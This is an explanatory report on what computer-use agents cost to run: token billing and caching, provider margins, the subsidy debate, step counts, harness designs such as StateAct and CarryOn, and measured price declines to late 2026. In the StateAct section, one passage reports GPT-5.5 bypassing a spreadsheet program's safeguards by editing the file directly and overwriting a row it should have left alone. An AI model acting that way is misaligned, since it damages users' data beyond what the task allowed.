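# Falling inference prices and the economic viability of computer-use agents

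## Computer-use agents, token prices and the two opposing forecasts

A computer-use agent is a language model that carries out tasks on a computer by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop such models, charge for them by the token, a small unit of text or image data, and one long task can use millions of tokens. Whether an agent costs less than a person doing the same job therefore depends heavily on the price of a token. Some forecasters expect that price to keep falling steeply, while others think that investors' money is holding it down and that providers will have to raise it once they need a profit.

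A computer-use agent can file an employee's expense claim after a trip, using the hotel receipt in her email, the card payment on her bank's website and the claim form in a web portal that her employer bought fifteen years ago. A program around the model, called the harness, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the instruction. The model replies with an action, such as a click at a certain point on the screen. The harness performs the action, takes a new screenshot and sends that back. Each round is one step, and the steps continue until the model replies that the claim has been filed.

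Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, lists 17 possible actions, including typing, scrolling, dragging and zooming in on small print. The model can combine several in one reply, such as clicking in a form field, typing an amount and taking a screenshot to check that it worked. Anthropic's sample code caps the number of rounds because an agent stuck in a loop keeps running up a bill.

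All this is a roundabout way to move a few numbers from one place to another. If the bank and the portal both had an application programming interface (API), which lets programs send requests directly to each other, a short script could do the job at almost no cost. A lot of business software has no API, or none that the customer is allowed to use. The screen is the only interface that all such software has, because people need it. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use, the Skills API* describes an agent that submits claims through an insurer's web portal, and quotes a customer whose agents work inside healthcare and insurance systems that have no API.

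That generality requires many steps, and the customer pays for tokens at each one. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Agents needed more than 250 steps per task in the strongest setting tested, compared with roughly 30 in the benchmark's first version.

### Tokens and how providers bill them

OpenAI describes tokens as the small units of information that its models process and generate. An English word is one or two tokens. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens, and screenshots are also billed as tokens. Token counts also depend on the model. Anthropic's *Pricing* notes that the company's newer models split the same text into about 30% more tokens than its older ones. A customer who moves to a newer model at the same price per million tokens therefore pays more for the same document.

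Providers bill tokens at three main rates. Fresh input is text or images that the model reads for the first time. Output is what the model writes, including the instructions for its clicks. Cached input exists because the harness sends the whole history of the task again at every step: the original instruction, the earlier screenshots, the earlier actions. The provider can store the results of processing that history and reuse them, and it charges far less for doing so. (Anthropic and OpenAI also add a surcharge of a quarter of the input rate or more when they first store the text.)

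| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

These are Anthropic's and OpenAI's list prices in autumn 2026, in US dollars per million tokens (OpenAI's are for shorter prompts). Output costs five times as much as fresh input in every row. The price of cached input ranges from a tenth of the fresh input price on OpenAI's models down to a fortieth on Fable 5.2.

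Anthropic gives the example of an hour of coding with Opus 5.5 that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. Without caching, the input costs 20 cents and the output 30 cents. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, only the input cost changes, falling to just under 5 cents. Caching saves much more for an agent that re-reads a growing history over hundreds of steps.

The list price applies to metered access, where the customer pays for each token. Customers can instead pay a flat monthly subscription for use up to some limit. Flat fees suit people who ask a chatbot a few questions a day, but they suit agents poorly because agents can run around the clock. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped subscribers from running the agent tool OpenClaw on their plans, explaining that it had not built its subscriptions for that kind of use, Futurism reported. Roytburg (2026) reports in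 *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, would like to charge business customers for completed work instead of tokens.

Few customers pay the list price on average. The effective price is what they pay per million tokens after caching, discounts and their choice of cheaper models. Roytburg cites data from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, that put the effective price for American businesses at 68 cents in September 2026. At the time, uncached input to the flagship models cost several dollars per million tokens.

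### Price, serving cost and margin

A price reveals little about what the provider spends. The serving cost of a token is the provider's outlay on chips, power and operations to process it. The gross margin is the share of the price left over after that:

margin = (price − serving cost) / price

Suppose a provider sells a million tokens for $4 and spends $2 on serving them, a gross margin of 50%. If it also spends $3 per million tokens sold on research, salaries and training the next model, it loses $1 per million despite that margin.

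People use "subsidy" for two kinds of loss, and much of the disagreement over AI prices comes from confusing them. If a provider charges less than it costs to serve a token, each extra token adds to the loss. If it charges more than the serving cost but too little to cover all its costs, growth can help. Training a model costs the same however many tokens the provider later sells, so enough volume can in principle pay for it. *Ways to think about token pricing* likewise treats serving as a marginal cost and training as a fixed one. It cites widely reported gross margins of 40–50% on inference (running a trained model to answer requests), alongside training bills far larger than revenue. On those figures, investors subsidise the company as a whole, but the average token sells for more than it costs to serve.

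The chip-industry analysts at SemiAnalysis ran long coding tasks on $200-a-month subscriptions until they hit the limits. Ed Zitron's *AI's Brokenomics* reports that one month's fee bought tokens worth $8,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or $14,000 at OpenAI's. David Rosenthal (2026), in *AI's Affordability Crisis*, reads this as a subsidy of up to 40 times at Anthropic and 70 times at OpenAI. He grants that this assumes list prices are not themselves subsidised, but it also assumes they are no higher than the cost of serving the tokens. SemiAnalysis assumed a 75% margin on list prices, which would put the cost of serving the $8,000 of Anthropic tokens at $2,000, or ten times the fee. A customer who exhausts the plan therefore gets tokens well below serving cost, even with a margin assumption that Zitron and Rosenthal both find absurdly generous. On the same assumption, a customer who uses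 a tenth of the limit would cost Anthropic exactly what she pays. These figures are for subscriptions and do not show that the metered tokens a business buys for its agents sell at a loss.

### The two forecasts

*Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), by Guido Appenzeller of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is the best-known statement of the optimistic view. It found that the cost of a given level of performance had been falling tenfold every year. Appenzeller attributed this to several independent causes: better chips, arithmetic with fewer digits, more efficient software, smaller models that match older large ones, better training methods, and free-to-download models that rival companies can host at thin margins. Because the causes are independent, the decline can continue if one of them stops. Appenzeller's firm invests in start-ups that build on cheap tokens, but he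 was more cautious than his followers tend to be. He called the future rate "very hard to predict" and thought the decline might slow.

The research group Epoch AI made the more careful measurements, tracking the lowest price at which a customer could buy a fixed score on each of six benchmarks. This constant-capability price fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Epoch AI doubts that the fastest declines will last, since they were also the most recent. It measured past prices, and others have extended its results into a forecast.

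On the other side, Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (March 2026) argued that AI companies were following Amazon and Uber, which both used investors' money to sell cheaply while they built a customer base and later had to charge enough to cover their costs. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to go public, and public shareholders will want profits. May Habib, chief executive of the AI company Writer, told Axios that the model companies would raise prices "because they have to".

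Zitron, a technology writer and persistent critic of the industry, has made this argument the longest. *Anthropic and OpenAI Have Begun The Subprime AI Crisis* restates his September 2024 forecast that providers selling at a heavy loss would have to raise their prices, and that the software companies built on top of them would have to follow. By June 2026 he had added that most users would refuse to pay the true cost, so the higher prices would not last and the business would fail. Rosenthal compares the strategy to a drug dealer's free first sample. Cheap access creates demand, the demand justifies enormous investment, and the return on that investment depends on customers being too dependent to leave when the price goes up.

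Rosenthal also presents evidence that some customers are already paying more. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI moved business customers from subscriptions to metered billing, and he quotes the head of a small company whose spending rose sevenfold on the first day. This increase did not require a change in list prices. Tunguz (2026), an investor, shares Rosenthal's view. *The Unsustainable Subsidy* found that flagship model prices fell and then rose over three years.

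The two camps are partly talking about different prices, so both can be right. Appenzeller and Epoch AI track how the price of a fixed level of capability changes over time. Axios, Zitron and Rosenthal consider what customers will pay for the service they actually use, which is often the newest model or a subscription to it. Appenzeller pointed out that OpenAI's leading model in late 2024 cost as much per output token as GPT-3 had at its launch, and Axios ends its article by accepting that the costs of AI will keep falling while customers' total spending has to rise.

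The two forecasts do conflict over why prices change. When news came in June 2026 that OpenAI was considering drastic cuts, Zitron insisted that the companies had not become more efficient and were giving up revenue to calm angry customers. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) records the cuts that followed over the next few months. Anthropic gave the opposite explanation for at least one of them, saying that Opus 5.5 takes less computing power to serve than Opus 5 and that its lower price reflects this. If the company's account is true, that cut could last without investors paying for it. A cut that comes out of the seller's margin is easier to reverse, provided that customers have no cheaper alternative.

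### The cost of a task

Rearranging the definition of margin separates these explanations, and one more line connects them to the agent:

cost of a task = tokens used × price per token

price per token = serving cost per token / (1 − margin)

The price here is an average over the three billing rates. Suppose the expense claim takes 2 million tokens of cached input, 100,000 of fresh input and 10,000 of output. Cached input dominates this mix, as Woolf reports it does for coding agents. At the Opus 5.5 rates, excluding the surcharge for storing text, the claim costs $0.40 + $0.40 + $0.20, or one dollar. The average price is about 47 cents per million tokens, far below the $4 rate for fresh input.

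If the customer pays $1 for the claim and the provider's margin is 50%, the provider spends 50 cents serving it. If the margin rises to 75% with nothing else changed, as the pessimists expect in one form or another, the customer pays $2. If the serving cost instead falls by three quarters and the margin stays at 50%, the customer pays 25 cents. If both happen, the customer pays 50 cents, half the original price, even though the provider now charges four times its serving cost instead of twice. The number of tokens can also rise or fall, and an agent that takes four times as many steps can undo a large price cut.

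The dollar pays for an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. If the agent files only half of its claims correctly, each correct one costs $2 in tokens, and someone still has to find the incorrect ones. The value of the tokens to the employer therefore depends on the success rate. The employer will compare the total cost, including checking, with the cost of having the employee file the claim herself.

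## How one computer task uses up tokens

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness sends the whole history again at every step. The hundredth request contains the ninety-nine steps before it, and the customer pays for them all again.

For the expense claim, the first request to the model contains the standing instructions, the list of available actions, the employee's task and a screenshot of her desktop. The second repeats all of that and adds the model's reasoning, its first click and a new screenshot. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), a guide for developers, puts each screenshot at 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, depending on its resolution.

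### What the re-reading costs

Suppose the first request is b tokens long and each step adds s tokens to the history. The model reads b tokens at the first step, b + s at the second, b + 2s at the third, and b + (N − 1)s at step N. Over all N steps this comes to

total input = N·b + s·N(N − 1)/2

The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the second grows roughly with its square. Take a task of 100 steps, with a first request of 5,000 tokens and 2,000 more at each step for a screenshot and the model's reply. The total input is 500,000 + 9,900,000 tokens, or 10.4 million. Only 203,000 of those are new, and the rest are repeats. If the model also writes 300 tokens per step, the bill at Claude Opus 5.5's list prices looks like this:

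| | Tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 203,000 | $0.81 | $0.81 |
| Re-read input | 10,197,000 | $40.79 | $2.04 |
| Output | 30,000 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Total | 10,430,000 | $42.20 | $3.45 |

Storing text would add another 20 cents to the cached bill, because Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens instead of $4 for input that it keeps for five minutes. Each re-read restarts the five minutes. If the agent asks the employee a question and she takes more than five minutes to answer, the stored text expires. Near the end of this task, processing and storing the history again would cost about a dollar. Anthropic also offers one-hour storage for $8 per million tokens.

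Under the same assumptions, the one-dollar expense claim described earlier would take about 44 steps. The 100-step task has a little over twice as many steps but costs nearly three and a half times as much. A 200-step task would cost about $10.90.

Woolf writes that cache reads make up 96 to 99% of "total token expenditure" for coding agents. In the example they are 98% of the input tokens but only 59% of the bill, since new input costs 20 times as much per token as cached input, and output 100 times as much. When Anthropic cut the price of cached input by 75% between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Woolf inferred from this share that the cost of using the model had fallen by 70 to 75%. At those models' list prices, the cost of the example task falls from $13.73 to $6.08, or 56%. His figure fits long tasks better, because the cost of re-reading grows faster than the other costs, but even at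 500 steps cache reads would be 88% of the Opus 5.5 bill.

Cache reads' share of the bill was also well below Woolf's figure in measurements from real computer tasks. In *Pack Light, CarryOn*, Lu, McAuley and Zhang (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7 on the long tasks of *OSWorld 2.0*, which used an average of 40.1 million tokens and cost an average of $36.83 each. Opus 4.7's cache reads cost 50 cents per million tokens. If all the tokens had been cache reads, they would have cost about $20 per task, so cache reads made up at most about 54% of the bill.

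### Unnecessary steps and unpredictable bills

Input grows with the square of the number of steps, so unnecessary steps raise the cost more than proportionally. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) worked out by hand the actions needed for each of the 369 tasks in the first OSWorld benchmark and compared 16 agents with these human solutions. The leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. At the upper end, an agent would take 100 steps on a task that needs 37. It would read almost seven times as much input as necessary, and the bill with caching would be $3.45 instead of $0.82.

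Abhyankar and colleagues also timed one agent, Agent S2 running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on 37 of the tasks. Calls to the model for planning and for checking the last action took 75 to 94% of the time. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones because the model had to process a longer history. One agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which takes a person less than 30 seconds. In these 2025 results, the best of the 16 agents completed 42.5% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5% on a revised version of the benchmark in 2026, and the newer agents may also take fewer unnecessary steps.

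Coding agents run the same loop, with file contents and test results in place of most screenshots, and researchers have measured their token use in more detail. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study involving Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, tested eight models on 500 real software problems, with each model attempting each problem four times. The agents used about a thousand times as many tokens as a model answering coding questions in a chat. Input accounted for most of the cost, even with caching. In a closer analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cache reads were the largest item in every phase, as they are in the example above.

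The same agent could also cost very different amounts to run on the same problem. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files.

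Bai and colleagues then had each model inspect a problem and estimate its token use before starting work. The correlation between estimated and actual use never rose above 0.39, where 1 is perfect, and every model guessed too low. Experts' time estimates were also a weak guide to token use. About 7% of the problems they expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem they expected to take over an hour.

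In *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026), Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, calls this "the fundamental bottleneck for result-based pricing for agents". A provider that charges for completed work, as OpenAI's finance chief would like to do, has to set a price before it knows the cost. This is a serious problem for a single unusual task, but a smaller one for a provider that handles thousands of similar claims and can base its price on the average. Estimates may also improve if they don't rely on the agent's own guess. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a cheap probe can predict the cost of a new coding task, and that describing the task more carefully sometimes cuts token use substantially.

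### The screen compared with a programming interface

Some of the expense comes from using the screen at all. For *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs*, Reflex, which sells tools for building internal business software, gave two Claude Sonnet agents the same job. They had to find the customer named Smith with the most orders, accept all of that customer's pending reviews and mark the latest pending order as delivered. One agent worked through screenshots and clicks, while the other called the application's functions directly through an API.

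The API agent made 8 calls, read about 12,000 input tokens and finished in 20 seconds. The screen agent averaged 53 steps, 551,000 input tokens and 17 minutes. The "45x" in the title is the ratio of input tokens. The screen agent also produced about 41 times as many output tokens, so without caching it would cost about 44 times as much. Caching would probably narrow the gap, since the longer run has far more repeated text to discount.

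Given the same six-sentence instruction as the API agent, the screen agent found one of the four pending reviews and moved on, because the other three were further down the page and nothing on the screen indicated that they existed. The agent finished the task only after Reflex wrote a 14-step walkthrough. Someone has to write such instructions for each job, and the token count doesn't include that labour.

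The comparison covers one task and one screen harness, with three runs on the screen and five through the API. The screen runs used between 407,000 and 751,000 input tokens. Reflex also has an interest in the result, because its software generates the kind of interface that won. The direction of the result is still easy to believe, since an API returns the complete list of reviews in one reply, while the screen agent has to scroll through it and use tokens on a screenshot each time. Reflex accepts that screen agents remain the right tool for software the customer cannot modify, which includes most of the cases that make computer-use agents attractive.

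### Doing more in each step

The formula suggests that an agent can save tokens while still using the screen, either by taking fewer steps or by carrying less history. It can take fewer steps by sending several actions at once, such as filling in a whole form before it looks at the screen again. Anthropic recommends this for actions that do not depend on one another's results. But if the first click misses, the agent types everything after it into the wrong place and doesn't find out until the next screenshot.

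Combining actions has saved little money in practice. When *OSWorld 2.0* let Claude Opus 4.8 do this, the average number of steps per task fell from 190.5 to 103, but the cost per task fell only from about $76 to $72. The agent took more actions in total, 482 per task instead of 190.5, and the text and images that result from them also go into the history, which reduces the savings from taking fewer steps.

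### Carrying less history

Dropping the oldest screenshot each time a new one arrives shortens the history but can make the task more expensive. The provider can reuse its stored work only for the opening stretch of a request that is identical to the previous one. If an early screenshot is removed, the customer pays the full rate for everything after it. At Opus 5.5's prices, re-reading 200,000 tokens from the cache costs 4 cents, while reading 50,000 tokens afresh costs 20. Trimming the history to a quarter of its length at every step could therefore make input five times as expensive.

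Anthropic advises developers to remove screenshots in batches instead. The harness lets them accumulate, then replaces 25 at once with a short note and keeps the latest three. The existing history doesn't change between removals, so caching keeps working. For tasks of more than about 50 actions, Anthropic also suggests having a model summarise the history periodically, because the agent can otherwise lose track of what it has already tried.

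A summary can leave out something the agent needs later. CarryOn, a method Lu and colleagues published in October 2026, tries to avoid this by relying on the saved work. Once the agent has inserted images into a presentation, for example, the saved file contains that progress, so the agent no longer needs the history of clicks that produced it. CarryOn replaces the old history with a record of the finished pieces and their locations and a list of the outstanding goals and constraints, and it keeps the most recent steps in full. Where possible, it checks that a file exists and has changed before discarding the steps that produced it.

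On OSWorld 2.0, CarryOn cut Opus 4.7's average token use from 40.1 million to 19.3 million per task and the cost from $36.83 to $23.62. The average request levelled off at about 65,000 tokens instead of growing past 200,000. Cost fell by only 36%, compared with 52% for tokens, partly because maintaining the records took extra model calls that cost $3.11 per task. CarryOn costs more at first and saves money only on long tasks, breaking even somewhere before the 200th step. On a set of web research questions, which used far fewer tokens, it saved just 7%. The savings would probably also be smaller on Opus 5.5, because its cached input costs 20 cents per million tokens instead of 50.

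The agent completed 19.4% of the tasks with CarryOn and 15.7% without it, a difference of four tasks out of 108, which is too small to prove an improvement. On a sample of 40 tasks, the unmodified agent and the agent with CarryOn both completed 22.5%. The agent completed 15% with either of two cruder methods, keeping only the recent messages or replacing the older ones with an ordinary summary.

### Working on files instead of pixels

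The largest reported saving came from an agent that hardly used the screen. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), published by Salesforce's AI research group in July, starts from the fact that a screenshot shows only part of what a program contains. A spreadsheet cell that displays 1,240 may hold that number or a formula that produces it. A few lines of code can open the file, read the formula, correct it and save the result without finding the cell on the screen.

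StateAct's main agent works without a mouse, writing commands and short programs to read and change files, application databases and other stored data. When it needs a website, it delegates the job to a second agent that works mainly from the page's underlying structure. When a job can only be done visually, such as dragging an object across a canvas, it calls a third agent that uses screenshots and clicks. Each helper starts with an empty history and sends back a short report. When the main agent declares the task finished, a separate checker that has seen none of its reasoning inspects the saved files. In one case, the checker found that only 8 of 14 events were in the calendar and sent the agent back to add the rest.

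Yang and colleagues tested the harness on OSWorld 2.0 with Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that achieved the benchmark's best published result. The cost per task fell from about $72 to $7.80, and the share of tasks completed rose from 20.6% to 26.9%. The agent that controls the screen was needed in only 28 of the 108 tasks and accounted for about 11% of model calls.

StateAct saved money even though it called the model more often, averaging about 155 calls per task against 103 steps in the reference run. The main agent made about 57 of those calls, and helpers made the rest in runs that averaged 23 calls each. If every call added the same amount of text, splitting one long run in this way would cut the re-reading by more than three quarters. Most of the calls also used text that the agent had asked for, rather than screenshots of the whole screen.

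The harness may not explain the whole ninefold saving. The reference run used the maximum thinking setting, while StateAct let the model decide how much to reason before each action. Anthropic found that the third-highest setting on the earlier Opus 4.7 came close to the best success rate with roughly half the output tokens of the maximum. Output in StateAct's test fell from 224,000 tokens per task to 100,000. At Opus 4.8's price of $25 per million output tokens, that directly accounts for only about $3 of the $64 saved, although longer reasoning also lengthens the history if the harness keeps it.

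The $72 is also suspiciously high. Opus 4.7 has the same list prices as Opus 4.8 and took more steps on the same benchmark when it could combine actions, yet it cost about $34 per task. Excluding output, the Opus 4.8 run cost about 65 cents per step. That would buy 1.3 million tokens at the cached rate, several times the history that Lu and colleagues measured for Opus 4.7 on these tasks. The most likely explanation is that much of the run's input was billed at the full rate, in which case better caching alone would have made it much cheaper. StateAct would still cost less than a quarter of the $34.

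The evidence that the harness improves the agent's work is stronger, because Yang and colleagues also tested it with parts removed. When they gave the main agent the mouse and blocked the screen specialist, it completed 18.5% of the tasks instead of 26.9%. An agent with only a command line completed 15.7%, fewer than the ordinary screenshot agent, so code cannot fully replace the screen. On the short tasks of the older OSWorld benchmark, StateAct made almost no difference, with 78.4% completed against 77.3%. The checker did not make the results trustworthy either. It approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results it received, mostly because the values were wrong and it had no independent source for the right ones.

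How much of the saving carries over to real offices depends on what the agent can access directly. It can open a spreadsheet on the employee's computer and read the structure of a web page, but it cannot open the database behind her employer's expense portal. Direct access also bypasses the safeguards in a program's interface. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, GPT-5.5 edited a workbook's underlying file instead of using the spreadsheet program and overwrote a row it should have left unchanged.

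Text doesn't always use fewer tokens than images. Many harnesses can supply an accessibility tree, a text description of every button and field in a window, which is also used by software such as screen readers. Abhyankar and colleagues found that including the tree could add thousands of tokens per step, and in five of the nine applications they sampled, the agent took more steps with it than with screenshots alone. StateAct's agent requests a particular cell or file, whereas the tree describes the whole window, including parts the agent may not need.

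### The cost of the machine

The agent also needs a computer to work on, usually a virtual machine rented from a cloud provider. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists a fee of 8 cents per hour, on top of tokens, for running an agent on the company's own service. At the pace of Reflex's screen agent, about 19 seconds per step, the 100-step task would take just over half an hour and incur a fee of 4 cents, about 1% of its token bill. A full desktop with licensed office software would cost more than this hosted session, but even ten times the rate would add 42 cents to a $3.45 task.

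## What token prices have done since 2020

Tokens make up nearly all of the cost of a computer-use agent's task. Published estimates of how fast token prices are falling range from 7% a year to 900-fold a year. They differ so widely mainly because some track the price of a fixed level of capability, some track the list prices of individual models, and some track the average price that customers pay.

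### The cheapest way to reach a given score

In a 2025 study, Epoch AI estimated how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell each year. One such score was the 33% that GPT-4 achieved on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Epoch AI went through the models in order of release and kept each one that reached the score at a lower price than all its predecessors. It then fitted a line to the logarithm of those prices to get the yearly rate of decline. Each price was a weighted average of the input and output token prices, in a ratio of three to one.

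On this average, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. GPT-4 Turbo matched its science score for $15 that November, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku for 50 cents in March 2024 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash for 13 cents in May 2024. Microsoft's Phi 4 lowered the price by only one more cent by the end of the year. The fitted rate of decline is 40-fold a year, although almost the whole fall took place in 14 months. The score to match was also low, since random guessing would score 25% on these four-option questions.

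Epoch AI repeated this for other scores and for five more benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics, coding and people's preferences between chatbots. The median decline was 50-fold a year. Judging by the prices it published, the slowest decline, 9-fold a year, was for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the general-knowledge test, which fell from $2 to 7 cents in 19 months. The fastest was for GPT-4o's score on the science questions, which fell from $7.50 to 12 cents in seven months. That is a 62-fold drop across four models, or roughly 900-fold a year at the same pace. When Epoch AI excluded prices from before 2024, the median rose to 200-fold a year. It found no clear evidence that shrinking profit margins had caused the falls, but it did not model the causes.

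The study excluded reasoning models, which can be cheap per token but expensive per answer because they write out long chains of thought before they answer. In September 2026 Epoch AI published an update that measures the cost per question instead. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of a given score fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The detailed measurements in the full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), begin in 2023, and coarser evidence suggests a similar pace since late 2021.

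The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, the decline has slowed to 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new score can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

Their main example is the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. A version of OpenAI's o3 model reached that score in January 2025 for an average of 30 cents per question, and GPT-5.6 Luna matched it less than 18 months later for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop. OpenAI launched Luna in June 2026 and cut its price by 80% at the end of July. The dates suggest that the comparison uses the lower price. If so, the drop was about 145-fold at Luna's launch price, and the July cut accounts for the remaining fivefold drop.

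### Why other studies find slower declines

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports a fall that looks even more dramatic, about 600-fold since 2020. It runs from GPT-3, at $60 per million input tokens in June 2020, to Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 10 cents in February 2025. Spread over those years, it comes to a little under 4-fold a year. Du's main estimates are slower still. He sorts models into price tiers and finds a half-life, the time in which a price halves, of 1.10 years for economy models and 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. A half-life converts to a yearly rate as follows:

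yearly fall = 2^(1 / half-life in years)

The price of economy models halves every 1.10 years, which means it falls about 1.9-fold a year. The price of mid-tier models falls about 1.6-fold a year. At Epoch AI's rate of 40-fold a year, prices halve about every ten weeks.

The gap comes mostly from how Du defines the tiers. A model is flagship if its input costs more than $5, mid-tier between 50 cents and $5, and economy below that. GPT-4, a flagship, cost $30 for input in 2023. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an economy model at 10 cents, outperforms GPT-4 on most benchmarks. Because that 300-fold fall crosses tiers, no tier's trend includes it. Within each tier, Du compares models that by definition cost similar amounts, however much better the later ones are.

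The trends also fit poorly. Time explains 19% of the variation in economy prices, 31% in mid-tier prices and 3% in flagship prices. Du apparently did not apply the tier limits strictly, because his mid-tier curve starts at $61. His half-lives are a rough guide to how prices have changed in each part of the market, and they cannot refute Epoch AI's figures for a fixed level of performance.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 list prices and combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability estimate per model. From January 2025 to July 2026, the list prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year, so customers who stayed with the same model saved little. After adjusting for capability, Zhu found a fall of about 40% a year, with a margin of error from 10% to 59%. The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly, so this whole decline came from buyers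 getting a better model for similar money. It happened in steps, when companies launched models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds the same pattern but a faster decline. It adjusts for speed and other features as well as capability, and gives more weight to heavily used models. On that basis, prices fell 71% a year between February 2024 and October 2026, almost entirely because of new models.

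| What the estimate follows | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model with a given score, per token | 2021–2025 | 9- to 900-fold, median 50-fold |
| Cheapest way to reach a given score, per question | 2023–2026 | 13-fold |
| All models, adjusted for quality and weighted by use | 2024–2026 | 3.4-fold |
| All models, adjusted for capability, unweighted | January 2025 – July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
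| Economy tier, no adjustment for capability | 2020–2026 | 1.9-fold |
| Each model's own list price | January 2025 – July 2026 | 1.07-fold |

Part of the remaining gap arises because Epoch AI follows a buyer who always moves to the cheapest adequate model, while Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models that few such buyers would choose. But Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest model above a fixed capability level, which fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the level. These rates are imprecise because only seven models met the higher level at the start and 14 met the lower. They also measure the price per token, whereas Roodman and Bye measure the price per question. Even so, the difference from 13-fold is large, and forecasts that extend Epoch AI's rate should allow for a much slower decline.

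Both methods depend on benchmark scores, which overstate a model's ability if its developer trained it on the test questions. If the model is also cheap, its score makes that level of ability look cheaper than it is. Zhu found signs of such training in six of the nine benchmarks he could check. Excluding those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the estimated price decline by between a third and more than half, depending on the statistical method.

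### List prices from June to November 2026

Zhu's main estimates stop at July 2026, just as OpenAI and Anthropic began cutting prices. The table below combines the announcements that Woolf collected with the prices of newer models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. *OpenRouter in November 2026* (overfeed.news, 2026) records those prices daily, but only for fresh input and output. All prices are in US dollars per million tokens. The last column shows what the 100-step task from the previous section would cost at these prices, with caching but without the surcharge for storing text.

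| Date | Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | $13.73 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 | $7.01 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $0.10 | $6.00 | $1.40 |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $2.75 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 | $6.86 |
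| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, after cut | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 | $0.28 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, after cut | $4.00 | $0.40 | $20.00 | $5.49 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $0.25 | $50.00 | $6.08 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | $13.73 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $2.75 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.14 |
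| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $3.45 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $1.73 |
| 30 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $4.86 |
| 30 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | – | $40.00 | – |
| 30 November | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | – | $10.00 | – |
| 30 November | Gemini 4 Neon | $3.00 | – | $15.00 | – |
| 30 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | $2.00 | – | $10.00 | – |

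The last column assumes that every model takes the same steps and uses the same number of tokens, which is unlikely. A Luna model may need more attempts than Fable, or fail altogether. OpenAI charges more for long prompts, and requests near the end of this task contain about 200,000 tokens, so its models may cost more than the table shows.

With those limits, the cost of the example task fell by half between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and by three quarters between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had identical rates for fresh input and output, but the task would cost more than twice as much on Astra because of its higher cached price. The only price change from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol was a halving of the cached rate, which lowered the task's cost by 37%. Woolf adds that GPT-6 Sol had disappointed users, while its replacement a week later performed about as well as Astra.

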